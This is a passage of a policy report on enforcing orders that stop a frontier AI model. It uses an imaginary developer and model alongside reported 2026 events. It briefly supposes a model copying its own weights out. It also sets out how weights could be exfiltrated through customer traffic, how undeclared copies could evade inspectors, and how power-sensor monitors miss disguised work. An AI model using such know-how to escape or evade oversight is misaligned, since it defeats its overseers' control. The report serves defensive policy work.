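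The agent that reorders drugs needs a separate decision. Before its access ends, it should finish or cancel the order it is working on. A pharmacist should then compare its log with the supplier's records, in case an order went through twice or not at all.

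## Freezing transfers of weights and securing them

An order that only suspends customers' access leaves the model's weights where they are. Under such an order, Larch, the imaginary company behind Heron, could still sell a copy to another firm, send one abroad or lose one to a thief.

Someone who stole the weights would not need a customer account and could ignore Larch's filters. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that whoever obtained a model's weights could remove its safeguards and redistribute it at scale. A suspension might make theft more likely. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary on ai.rud.is, says Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as developers close easier ways to access a model's abilities. Anthropic was discussing its own customer checks, but a government suspension would cut off access more completely.

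### The 2025 export rule

The nearest American precedent for a weight freeze is an export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and never enforced. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Companies would have needed a licence to send those weights to any other country. Officials would normally have approved applications for companies based in 18 listed countries and territories, such as Japan and Germany, and refused the rest.

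As the law firm Perkins Coie explains, the rule exempted published weights and any closed model that needed less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved, which is a sensible answer to the problem of substitutes.

The rule did not restrict customers' hosted access. Its full text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), allowed data-centre operators covered by its security conditions to keep offering it. Lutnick's June 2026 letter did nearly the opposite, as it mainly affected people who never held the weights.

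Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet its main security requirements, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Steptoe). The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the formal notice of rescission was still to come, and Mayer Brown still described a policy of non-enforcement in June 2026. The rule is therefore useful as an example of drafting, but nobody knows how well it would have worked.

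Even if fully enforced, it would not have frozen transfers of weights inside the United States. Both it and the June letter covered exports, re-exports and "in-country" transfers, but in export law an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Neither document would have stopped Larch from sending Heron to a new American cloud company in Ohio, as long as no foreigner gained access to the weights.

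### What counts as a transfer

A freeze needs a broader definition of "transfer" than export law provides. A transfer could mean that a copy of the weights comes to exist at a new site, or that a new person or organisation gains the power to copy the weights or decide where they go. The table applies this definition to Heron.

| Event | Is it a transfer? | What a freeze should do |
|---|---|---|
| Larch copies Heron to its own new data centre | Yes | Ban it, unless officials approve a move to a safer site |
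| A third cloud company receives its first copy | Yes | Ban it |
| Larch makes a backup | Only at a new site, or if someone new can unlock it | Permit it at an existing site |
| A French engineer in Boston joins the Heron team | Only if she could copy the weights | Apply the same test as for her American colleagues |
| Government testers receive a copy | Yes | Permit it, with a log and an end date |
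| Another company buys Larch | Yes, although no file moves | Require approval before the sale |
| Larch sends a fine-tuned Heron to a new customer's building | Yes | Treat it like the original |
| A rival trains a smaller model on Heron's answers | No | Limit the rival's access to Heron |

Backups are easier to handle if Larch encrypts them. An encrypted copy is useless without its key, so sending someone the key should count as a transfer even if the file doesn't move. Otherwise, Larch could store an encrypted copy with a partner before the freeze and email the key afterwards.

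The engineer's case depends on the purpose of the order. The June letter at first covered Anthropic's foreign staff, while the 2025 rule exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the listed allies. If the purpose is to prevent theft, her nationality matters less than whether she needs direct access to the weights. Most engineers can do their work by sending Heron questions.

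Government testers often need only hosted access with the safeguards switched off. If they need the weights, for example to study how a model works internally, the freeze should allow them to get a copy. But a copy in a government laboratory is another target for thieves, so the log should record when the laboratory destroys it.

The definition of a transfer has to include changes of control, because a buyer could acquire Heron without anyone moving a file. Past orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bound a company's successors and required it to report a merger or sale within 14 days of the change. That is too late for a dangerous model, because the buyer's staff could have copied the weights by then.

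Fine-tuning changes some of a model's numbers but keeps most of what it learned. The 2025 rule expressly included foreign-made models that someone had fine-tuned or compressed. According to Perkins Coie, closed models built on open-weight ones became controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. That test would suit a freeze poorly because it measures how much a company has added to a harmless starting point, not how much of the dangerous original remains. A tiny amount of further training should not exempt Heron from the order.

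Distillation, or training another model on Heron's answers, does not transfer any weights, so a freeze on transfers cannot prevent it. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Limits on access can make distillation harder. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic treats an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they measurably improve another model at high-risk tasks. Anthropic shortens or rewrites some of the reasoning that Fable 5 would otherwise reveal, but concedes that this is "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around it. Larch's own distilled models are easier to deal with because the order could name them, as the FRONTIER Act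 would for new models that rely substantially on the old one's outputs.

### What a workable freeze would ban, permit and log

The freeze should begin with a list of every site that holds Heron and everyone who can copy it. Larch could list its own servers and those it runs on cloud B. Cloud A and the electricity company would have to supply their own lists, because Larch cannot see into their systems. The order would then ban publishing the weights, storing them at new sites, transferring them to new holders, and giving anyone else the ability to copy them.

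The order should permit everything that happens within a listed site. Loading Heron onto another machine there would not count as a transfer, so ordinary scaling could continue and a failed server would not take the model offline. Larch could also move a copy between two listed sites. In a fire or a break-in, Larch might need to use an unlisted site, and the order could allow that if Larch told officials within a day and later destroyed the extra copy.

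For each new copy, Larch should log the time, the source and destination, the reason, the two people who approved it, and a digital fingerprint of the file. It should also log the copy's eventual destruction. A fingerprint changes completely if a single number in the file changes, so a slightly altered Heron would look like an unrelated model unless Larch recorded which version it came from.

A freeze also makes other orders easier to carry out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that monitoring a model's use requires monitoring every running copy, and recommends keeping the weights in a few known places. A freeze would stop the weights from spreading to more places while officials decided what to do, but it could not reduce the number of places that already had them.

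### Securing the copies that exist

A freeze on transfers stops only people who obey it. A duty to secure the weights is meant to stop thieves, disloyal employees and, possibly, the model itself if it tries to copy its weights to an outside computer.

Freezing and securing weights also starts with an inventory of the copies. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A freeze that listed only data centres would miss those copies. Larch should delete them, along with any others it doesn't need. As an invented example, if each of ten sites had an independent 1% chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 9.6%, compared with about 2% for two sites. The benefit of having fewer sites would be smaller if one stolen administrator's password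 opened all of them.

Larch should also cut the number of people who can reach the weights. Anthropic requires two people to approve access and makes staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. These are two of the ten controls that ai.rud.is lists from the August report. Others include physical security keys, a rule that only approved programs can run, and restrictions on where in the cloud anyone can store weights, which are already a small freeze enforced by software. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six, so outsiders cannot tell how complete the controls are.

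Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights because the files are very large. Suppose Heron's weights fill two terabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 231 days to send them out. Larch could impose that limit on an internal storage system, but not on its whole customer service. If 100,000 people were reading answers at once, each receiving 200 bytes of text a second, the service would send out 20 megabytes a second. A thief who could replace all that text with pieces of Heron's weights would finish in about 28 hours. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, which would make the model somewhat worse, would cut that to about seven hours.

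The 2025 rule required data-centre operators that held controlled weights to cap each connection at the rate at which it legitimately needed to send data. If the cap would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict the connection to a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions, and review it for ways to steal the model. Operators also had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used.

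Hardware can protect weights even from someone who controls the server. The chip receives the weights in encrypted form, decrypts them internally and encrypts anything it sends out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) finds that current commercial chips do this only in part. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on a separate processor. Manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks. New protections take years to develop, so an emergency order could not produce them in time.

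Monitoring tells Larch when the other measures have failed. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, but they had already had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They did not get the weights. If they had copied them in that time, shutting the contractors out would not have stopped them using the model, because nobody can revoke a copy on someone else's computer. A security duty should therefore require Larch to report any theft at once. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law should treat unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident.

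### How secure the leading developers are

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal weights (recounted in *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, co-author Dan Lahav's company) and defined five levels of security. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals who make a moderate, untargeted effort. Level 3 protects against criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 stops most ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 could plausibly stop even their highest-priority ones.

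Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had tightened its protection against non-state attackers. Its policy also covered threats from its own employees and from state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the company expected to need protection against theft by states later. By August 2026 the company's policy still excluded sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

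On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays that both companies were at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below level 3. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic's rating fits the company's own account, since level 3 is meant to include insiders. Other developers may be less secure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some have made no public commitment on weight security.

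According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry reach level 4 and guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive. Cloud companies need to meet the same standard because they also hold copies of the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* makes this point about an earlier policy, arguing that a promise to resist corporate spies has to include spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

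If ordered to raise its security level, Larch could probably delete spare copies of the weights and remove most people's access within days. The 2025 rule gave data centres a year to meet an existing federal standard for highly sensitive systems, plus extra controls for weights. Reaching Level 5 would take much longer. Thiergart and colleagues, who work with security staff from the leading laboratories, want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. They are planning for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. For the six-month target, they assume that the developer has already built special facilities and bought the right hardware.

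Their draft would also be hard to combine with a public service. Under it, the weights stay in sealed enclaves, each within a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Any transfer above the enclave's data limit has to travel on an encrypted physical device. Larch could train Heron on such a network and let its engineers use the model there, but customers could not reach it over the internet. The design therefore suits a suspended model better than one on sale. A government that expects to suspend models should pay for a few such buildings in advance, because it could not build one during an emergency.

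### Preserving or deleting the weights

A freeze stops copies of the weights from spreading but lets Larch delete them. Under a preservation duty, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, Larch must keep at least one copy. A government can combine a freeze with that duty or with a deletion order, but it must choose whether the last copy is kept or deleted.

Preserving a model's weights lets investigators repeat a dangerous result and lets the developer test a repair. It also makes a mistaken order much easier to correct. Fable 5 returned 19 days after it went offline, but if its weights had been deleted, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement. The weights alone may not be enough, because to reconstruct an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face, investigators would also need the agents' transcripts, the tools they could use and the exact settings of the safeguards. Perez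 found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed fully specifies what a company must preserve.

A preserved model can still be stolen. Larch could reduce this risk by keeping one encrypted copy offline, deleting every other copy, and splitting the key between itself and a court so that neither could run Heron alone. This seems better than total deletion in most cases. Total deletion makes more sense if investigators have finished, nobody expects to use the model again, and no one can protect it from the attackers who want it.

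Deletion is also hard to prove. Larch can show an inspector a destroyed disk, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. A complete log would help, because an inspector could match each copy to a record of its destruction. But a log that Larch started on the day of the freeze would miss any copy an engineer had made before then. Deletion also doesn't remove Larch's knowledge of how to build another Heron. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can pass to a rival in a brief conversation.

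The FTC has been ordering companies to delete models since 2019. Its first order required the political data firm Cambridge Analytica to delete improperly obtained personal data and "any algorithms or equations" that came from it (quoted in Locke Lord, 2024). Later cases involved a children's diet app, Amazon's Ring cameras and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, among others.

The clearest template for an AI order is the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with customers' biometric data, and to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand further sworn reports and interview staff. In January 2022 the company reported that it had deleted the models. The law firm Mintz (2024)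 concludes that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, which is probably right, but the evidence it cites is Everalbum's own report.

These orders mostly punish the misuse of data. In the Everalbum case, one FTC commissioner argued that companies should not keep technology that gets much of its value from "ill-gotten data" (quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel). Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC required deletion in the diet app's case even though the algorithms themselves were not at issue. That reasoning suits frontier models poorly. Read literally, the Everalbum wording could require Larch to destroy all of Heron over a few unlawful photographs in its training data, yet it would not require the deletion of a dangerous model trained on lawful data.

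Rite Aid is a closer precedent because the FTC's complaint was about the company's use of facial recognition, which wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* distinguishes deletion based on data from deletion based on use. But both Everalbum and Rite Aid agreed to settle, and neither had a model that a foreign government was likely to want to steal.

For a dangerous model, the most useful part of the Everalbum order is its exception to the deletion requirement. The company could keep material if a government agency asked for it or the law required it as evidence, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once that reason no longer applied, the company had 30 days to swear that it had deleted the remaining material. A government could similarly preserve one secured copy of Heron during the investigation and order its deletion only if the findings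 justified that.

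## Enforcing an order: inspection, penalties and models out of reach

Officials enforcing any stop order can easily check whether the public is still using a model, but not whether the company is using it internally or someone is running an undeclared copy. When Fable 5 went offline on the night of 12 June 2026, anyone with an account could see that it had, but no outsider could see whether Anthropic's foreign engineers had also stopped using it, as the order required.

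### How an official would know that a model has stopped

The cheapest check is to try to use the model. An inspector can open ordinary accounts with Larch, the imaginary developer of Heron, and with every company that resells Heron, and keep sending requests after the deadline. Larch must not know which accounts are the inspector's, or it could refuse those and serve everyone else. It might also keep selling Heron under an older model's name. To catch that, the inspector should record Heron's answers to a few hundred unusual questions before the order takes effect, then compare them with the answers from whatever Larch sells afterwards. These tests would miss any use of the electricity company's private copy or use by Larch's own engineers.

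Server and cloud records cover more uses. Larch's servers log requests, and its cloud suppliers bill it for computing time. The suppliers' records are better evidence because Larch cannot edit them, but they may show only how much computing Larch bought, not which model it ran. If the total stayed level after the order, Larch might have moved its customers to an older model or kept Heron running. Larch holds the only records for its own data centres.

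On-site inspectors can examine the machines and look for files that match Heron's digital fingerprint. But they can visit only the sites they know about, and a hidden copy doesn't need much space. If Heron's weights take up two terabytes, they fit on a single disk and in the memory of 15 Nvidia H200 chips, so a secret copy could run on two or three servers in a rented room.

The AI Kill Switch Act, Representative Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also let the Department of Homeland Security take testimony under oath and subpoena documents. A company would have to confirm that it had carried out an order, but not under oath. The department should ask a named executive for a sworn statement, since that person could then be prosecuted for lying. But even an honest executive may not know about a copy of the model on a researcher's machine.

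Secret internal use would probably come to light through an employee, because engineers usually know which model they are using. According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Those laws might not protect a programmer outside the safety team who reported that Heron was still writing code. The EU's rule is better suited to enforcing a stop order, because it protects people who report any breach of the AI Act.

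### Checking what the hardware is running

Researchers are also looking for ways to check what AI chips are doing without relying on anyone's honesty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap network traffic, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until research advances substantially.

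They cover agreements between rival states on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Checking a domestic company is easier in one way because the government can enter the building and compel testimony, but it may be looking for something far smaller.

Compute accounting shows why that matters. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains, a developer registers what its chips have done, and a verifier checks the register, partly by rerunning some of the work. The developer then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a receipt for each job, and these receipts could also show which model a company has deployed. Suppose Larch has 10,000 chips and can account for 98% of their time. The missing 2% equals 200 chips working around the clock. That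 is far too few to train a new frontier model, but enough to run ten copies of Heron if each copy needs 20 chips.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor to measure the electric current going into one H200 chip for 23.4 hours. A detector learned the pattern of permitted work, which was running a model or sitting idle, and flagged anything else. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 bursts of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

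The detector depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added a minute and a half of training to the half-hour recording that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed the best-disguised training run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. False alarms could also be a problem at a large site. At the rate in the test, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, but that rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

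The model in this experiment had only 168 million parameters (weights), a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. Kimpson also did not test whether the sensor could distinguish one model's inference from another's. An inspector would need to tell them apart if Larch had to stop Heron but could keep running an older model. The method looks more promising for an order that leaves the chips idle. In a related study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham used simulations to look for hidden training in the power use of a whole data centre.

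*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device to monitor the data links between a data centre and the outside world. The device would record a digital fingerprint of all the traffic, while the operator kept the data itself. An auditor could later choose fingerprints at random and have a secure facility check the matching data. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

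This could expose engineers who query Heron from their desks, because their requests have to enter the data centre. It would work less well if Heron were helping to train its successor inside the building, since nothing would have to leave until the work was finished. It would not find undeclared sites. The paper only specifies the device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

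An official who had to enforce an order in December 2026 would therefore depend mainly on test accounts, records, inspectors and employees.

### Would the fines work?

The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is about 15% of daily revenue, which is about $137 million.

Whether such a fine deters the developer depends on how much it earns from the forbidden model. Suppose the model brings in half of the developer's revenue, or $68.5 million a day, and running it costs half that amount. Defying the order would then earn the developer about $34 million a day, more than the $20 million daily fine. At the same profit margin, the fine would exceed the gain only if the model brought in less than about 29% of the developer's revenue.

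The same fine is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, the bill's threshold. A flat maximum can therefore ruin a small developer without deterring a large one. Congress could fix this by setting the maximum at $20 million or all of the day's revenue from the model, whichever is higher.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.5 billion for the larger company. That equals 75 days of the American fine, or 11 days of the company's worldwide revenue. But an EU order affects only European sales. If those were a fifth of the total and had the same 50% margin, the company would need about 110 days of European sales to earn back the fine. After that, defying the order would be profitable again unless the Commission imposed another fine.

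Fines deter secret use even less. If a developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a $20 million fine costs it $2 million on average. It may gain much more than that by using its best model to build the next one.

The Kill Switch Act also has a generous exception for a violation caused by a "technical defect", if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a faulty switch left Heron running for those 30 days, Larch could avoid up to $600 million in fines. A court would probably reject this excuse if Larch had created the defect on purpose, but officials would have to prove that it had.

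The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate would instead set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying with its evaluation programme. That minimum is less than 1% of the larger company's daily revenue, so the fine's effect would depend on how far it exceeded the minimum.

Courts have stronger tools. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Attorney General could sue as soon as the Secretary of Homeland Security believed a violation was about to happen. If a company ignored an injunction, the judge could hold it in contempt and impose daily fines that rose until it obeyed. The judge could also jail an executive who was able to comply but refused.

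Personal liability matters because a company can treat a fine as a business expense, but not an executive's prison sentence. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to 10 years in prison for a wilful breach, and export-control law, which Lutnick used in June, already allows up to 20.

### Models that anyone can download

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* said the model was available that day through the company's own apps and API, and promised the weights by 4 November. Until it published the weights, Moonshot could have ended public use by switching off its own service. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. An order to keep them private would have had to come in the 12 days between the announcement and the promised release date, and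 realistically only China's government could have issued it.

Moonshot did take one precaution that stays with every copy of the model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This reduced the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%, so the released model was still much better at hacking. Someone with suitable data and enough computing power could probably train some of the missing ability back in.

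After release, Moonshot can still close its own service, delete its download page and enforce its licence. Willison (2026) quotes a term in Kimi K3's licence that requires model-hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. If K3.1 Pro has the same term, Moonshot could refuse to sign new agreements and perhaps end existing ones. This would give Moonshot some power over large hosts, but criminals would ignore the licence.

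Hugging Face could remove Moonshot's page, but other people's copies would remain unless it found and removed them too. Another user has posted a duplicate of an earlier model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and Moonshot's *Kimi K3* also appears on a Dell-branded version of the site. Hugging Face could use fingerprints to find exact copies, but not altered ones. None of the forty instruments Perez surveyed is addressed to sites that distribute models.

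Companies that host the model can do more. By late July, Willison had found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. NVIDIA (2026) added it as a trial service in August. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. If the main hosts dropped the model, most casual users would lose access, but a foreign government, or a criminal group that could rent a few servers, could still run it.

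Ordering hosts to drop only Kimi might achieve little, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, according to Moonshot. An order to hosts would make more sense if it covered every model above a certain level of ability.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would treat open release as deployment, as Biometric Update notes, so an American developer could face the daily fine for publishing weights without complying. The fine might prevent a release, but it could not recover weights already published.

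### Developers abroad

A foreign developer can ignore an order if it has no staff or property in the country that issued it. The European Commission can require Moonshot to withdraw a model from the EU market, for instance, but it may struggle to collect a fine from a company whose assets are all in China.

The government can then ban the product from its market. It might block the app and website and forbid domestic companies to pay for or host the model. According to Perez, China's 2023 generative AI rules already let its internet regulator call on other agencies to take technical measures against foreign services. In the United States, the existing emergency order on imported communications technology would fit a Chinese hosted service much better than it fits Fable 5, though Moonshot's American customers might still invoke the exemption for "informational materials".

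A market ban protects customers from a harmful product better than it protects a country from attackers. Customers can evade the ban with software that hides their location, but most businesses would obey it. An attacker in another country is outside the market and can keep using the model.

Washington also has some influence over Chinese developers through the chips they need. But export controls restrict who can obtain chips, not how they are used afterwards, as Perez points out. Developers can also evade the controls, if the White House was right when it accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. To stop Moonshot from running a model in China, the United States would need the Chinese government's cooperation, and probably some of the verification methods still in development.

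### Orders to cloud companies

A government could also stop a model through cloud companies if the developer refuses to cooperate or is abroad. Perez proposes an emergency law that would let the agency overseeing an AI system order these companies to interrupt specified activity by AI agents when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The law would also cover sites that host models and gateways that connect agents to other software. None of the instruments he surveyed gives a government this power.

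Governments have relied on goodwill in the past. Perez describes how antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. But one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

The Kill Switch Act would cover some cloud companies, even if they did not build the model. A company comes under the bill if it runs a model, sells access to it and earns at least $500 million a year from it. That might include a large reseller of a popular American model, but probably not the smaller companies that host Kimi. A company that only rents out machines would not be covered.

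The main objection is that orders to cloud companies would also stop lawful users. This is a modest problem when the cloud company sells access to Heron directly. It knows which requests go to Heron, so it can remove that model and leave the others running. Heron's lawful users would lose access, but they would also lose it under an order to Larch.

The objection is much stronger when customers rent machines and install their own software. The cloud company may know that a customer has 20 chips, but not what the customer is running on them. To find out, it would have to look inside the machines rented by hospitals, banks and all its other customers. Some customers use encryption that prevents even the cloud company from doing so.

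The company could instead guess from patterns of use which customers are running Heron, but it would often be wrong. Suppose 1,000 customers rent enough chips to run Heron and five of them do. A test that caught all five but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would also flag about 20 lawful users. If the company disconnected everyone flagged, about four out of five of the customers it cut off would be lawful users.

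Perez would require each order to identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it. Affected parties could get a prompt review. He also warns that someone could forge a stop command, so the recipient must be able to check that it is genuine. These conditions are sensible, but they don't solve the problem of hidden copies on rented machines. An order to stop those copies should name particular accounts, based on evidence from elsewhere. The law should also limit the penalty for failing to find a hidden copy, because a cloud company that fears a large fine will cut off any customer it has doubts about.

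### Do stops push users to foreign models?

Five Democratic senators argued in August that unpredictable American restrictions encourage customers to adopt Chinese models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They noted that the share price of a Chinese AI laboratory under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June order. They also noted that the company OpenAI's agents attacked in July used a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused some of the work.

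Neither the share price nor the July example shows that the June order caused many users to switch models. The share price reflects what investors expected, and the senators do not rule out other causes. The July example shows that a company will switch to a Chinese model when American ones don't do what it needs, but the obstacle was the models' safety filters, not a government order. In June, Anthropic's customers still had other American models to use, and Fable soon returned. Data on customers' use of each model before and after 12 June would be better evidence, but the letter does not provide it.

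The senators' worry is more plausible for a long or repeated stop, especially one that affects several American developers at once. Chinese models have also become better substitutes. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A company that wants a model nobody can take away may find one with downloadable weights attractive even if it performs slightly worse.

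The senators supported action against serious risks and were not asking the government to give up stop orders. They wanted public standards so that customers could predict when the government might restrict a model. A company choosing between Larch and Moonshot would probably worry less about a power with published conditions and an expiry date than about another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

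## Contesting an order and lifting it

A stop order may end before any court rules on it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. In March, during a separate dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had asked a federal appeals court to suspend a government measure while the case continued. The court took 28 days to refuse and 200 days to decide the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

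### What a developer can demand

If the Commerce Department wanted to suspend Heron, Larch would want written notice, the reasons, and enough of the evidence to answer it. It would also want a hearing before someone who had not already decided the matter, a stay (a suspension of the order while the challenge continues), and a court ruling. How much of this Larch gets, and whether it comes before or after the shutdown, depends on the Constitution and the statute officials use.

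The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone, including a company, of liberty or property without due process of law. The government must normally give notice and a chance to object before it acts. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake that better procedure would prevent, and the burden of that procedure on the government.

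In an emergency, officials may act first and hear objections later. The Supreme Court held in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908) that the city could seize and destroy food it considered rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it applied the same reasoning to inspectors who close a mine because of an imminent danger to the public.

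The later hearing has to be prompt. New York racing officials lost part of *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) because they had suspended a horse trainer without assuring him of a quick hearing. But in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) the court accepted that a suspended bank president might wait up to 90 days for a decision, five times as long as the June order lasted.

Officials also need a specific reason for haste. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the example of a suspected terrorist group that might move its money if warned. Without such a reason, an agency that labels an organisation a security risk must first notify it, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had applied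 that rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

Freezing weights is like freezing the terrorist's bank account, because a warning would give Larch time to make extra copies. Suspending hosted access is urgent because attackers could use the model during the notice period. In June, officials spent hours on the telephone with Anthropic before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived, so they had time to write down what the bypass did. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. Wider consultation might have shown officials that this would happen.

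If officials had good reason to fear an attack within days, they could probably act in June without a hearing. The letter's lack of detail is harder to defend, because a company can't make good use of a later hearing if it doesn't know what claims it has to answer.

### Emergency orders in aviation and nuclear power

Two older regulators can order dangerous machines stopped immediately, and both have rules for contesting such orders quickly. The aviation column covers Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) orders against a company's or pilot's certificate.

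| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Export-control letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A safety emergency that requires immediate action | A need to protect public health, safety or interest, or a wilful violation | For the military-intelligence rule used in June, an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, certain foreign forces |
| Takes effect | At once | At once, if the order says so | At once |
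| First objection | Within 48 hours, to a separate safety board, which has five days to decide whether there is an emergency | A motion to lift the immediate effect, which regulatory staff must answer within five days | An appeal within 45 days to an official of the same bureau |
| Full decision | Within 60 days | After a hearing, with no fixed deadline | No fixed deadline |
| Court | Federal appeals court | Federal appeals court | Only a few kinds of claim |

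The aviation rule is the better model for AI because someone outside the FAA quickly checks whether there is an emergency, without having to settle whether the aircraft operator is safe. For Heron, a panel of technically trained judges could check within five days whether the bypass exists and whether waiting for a full hearing would be dangerous.

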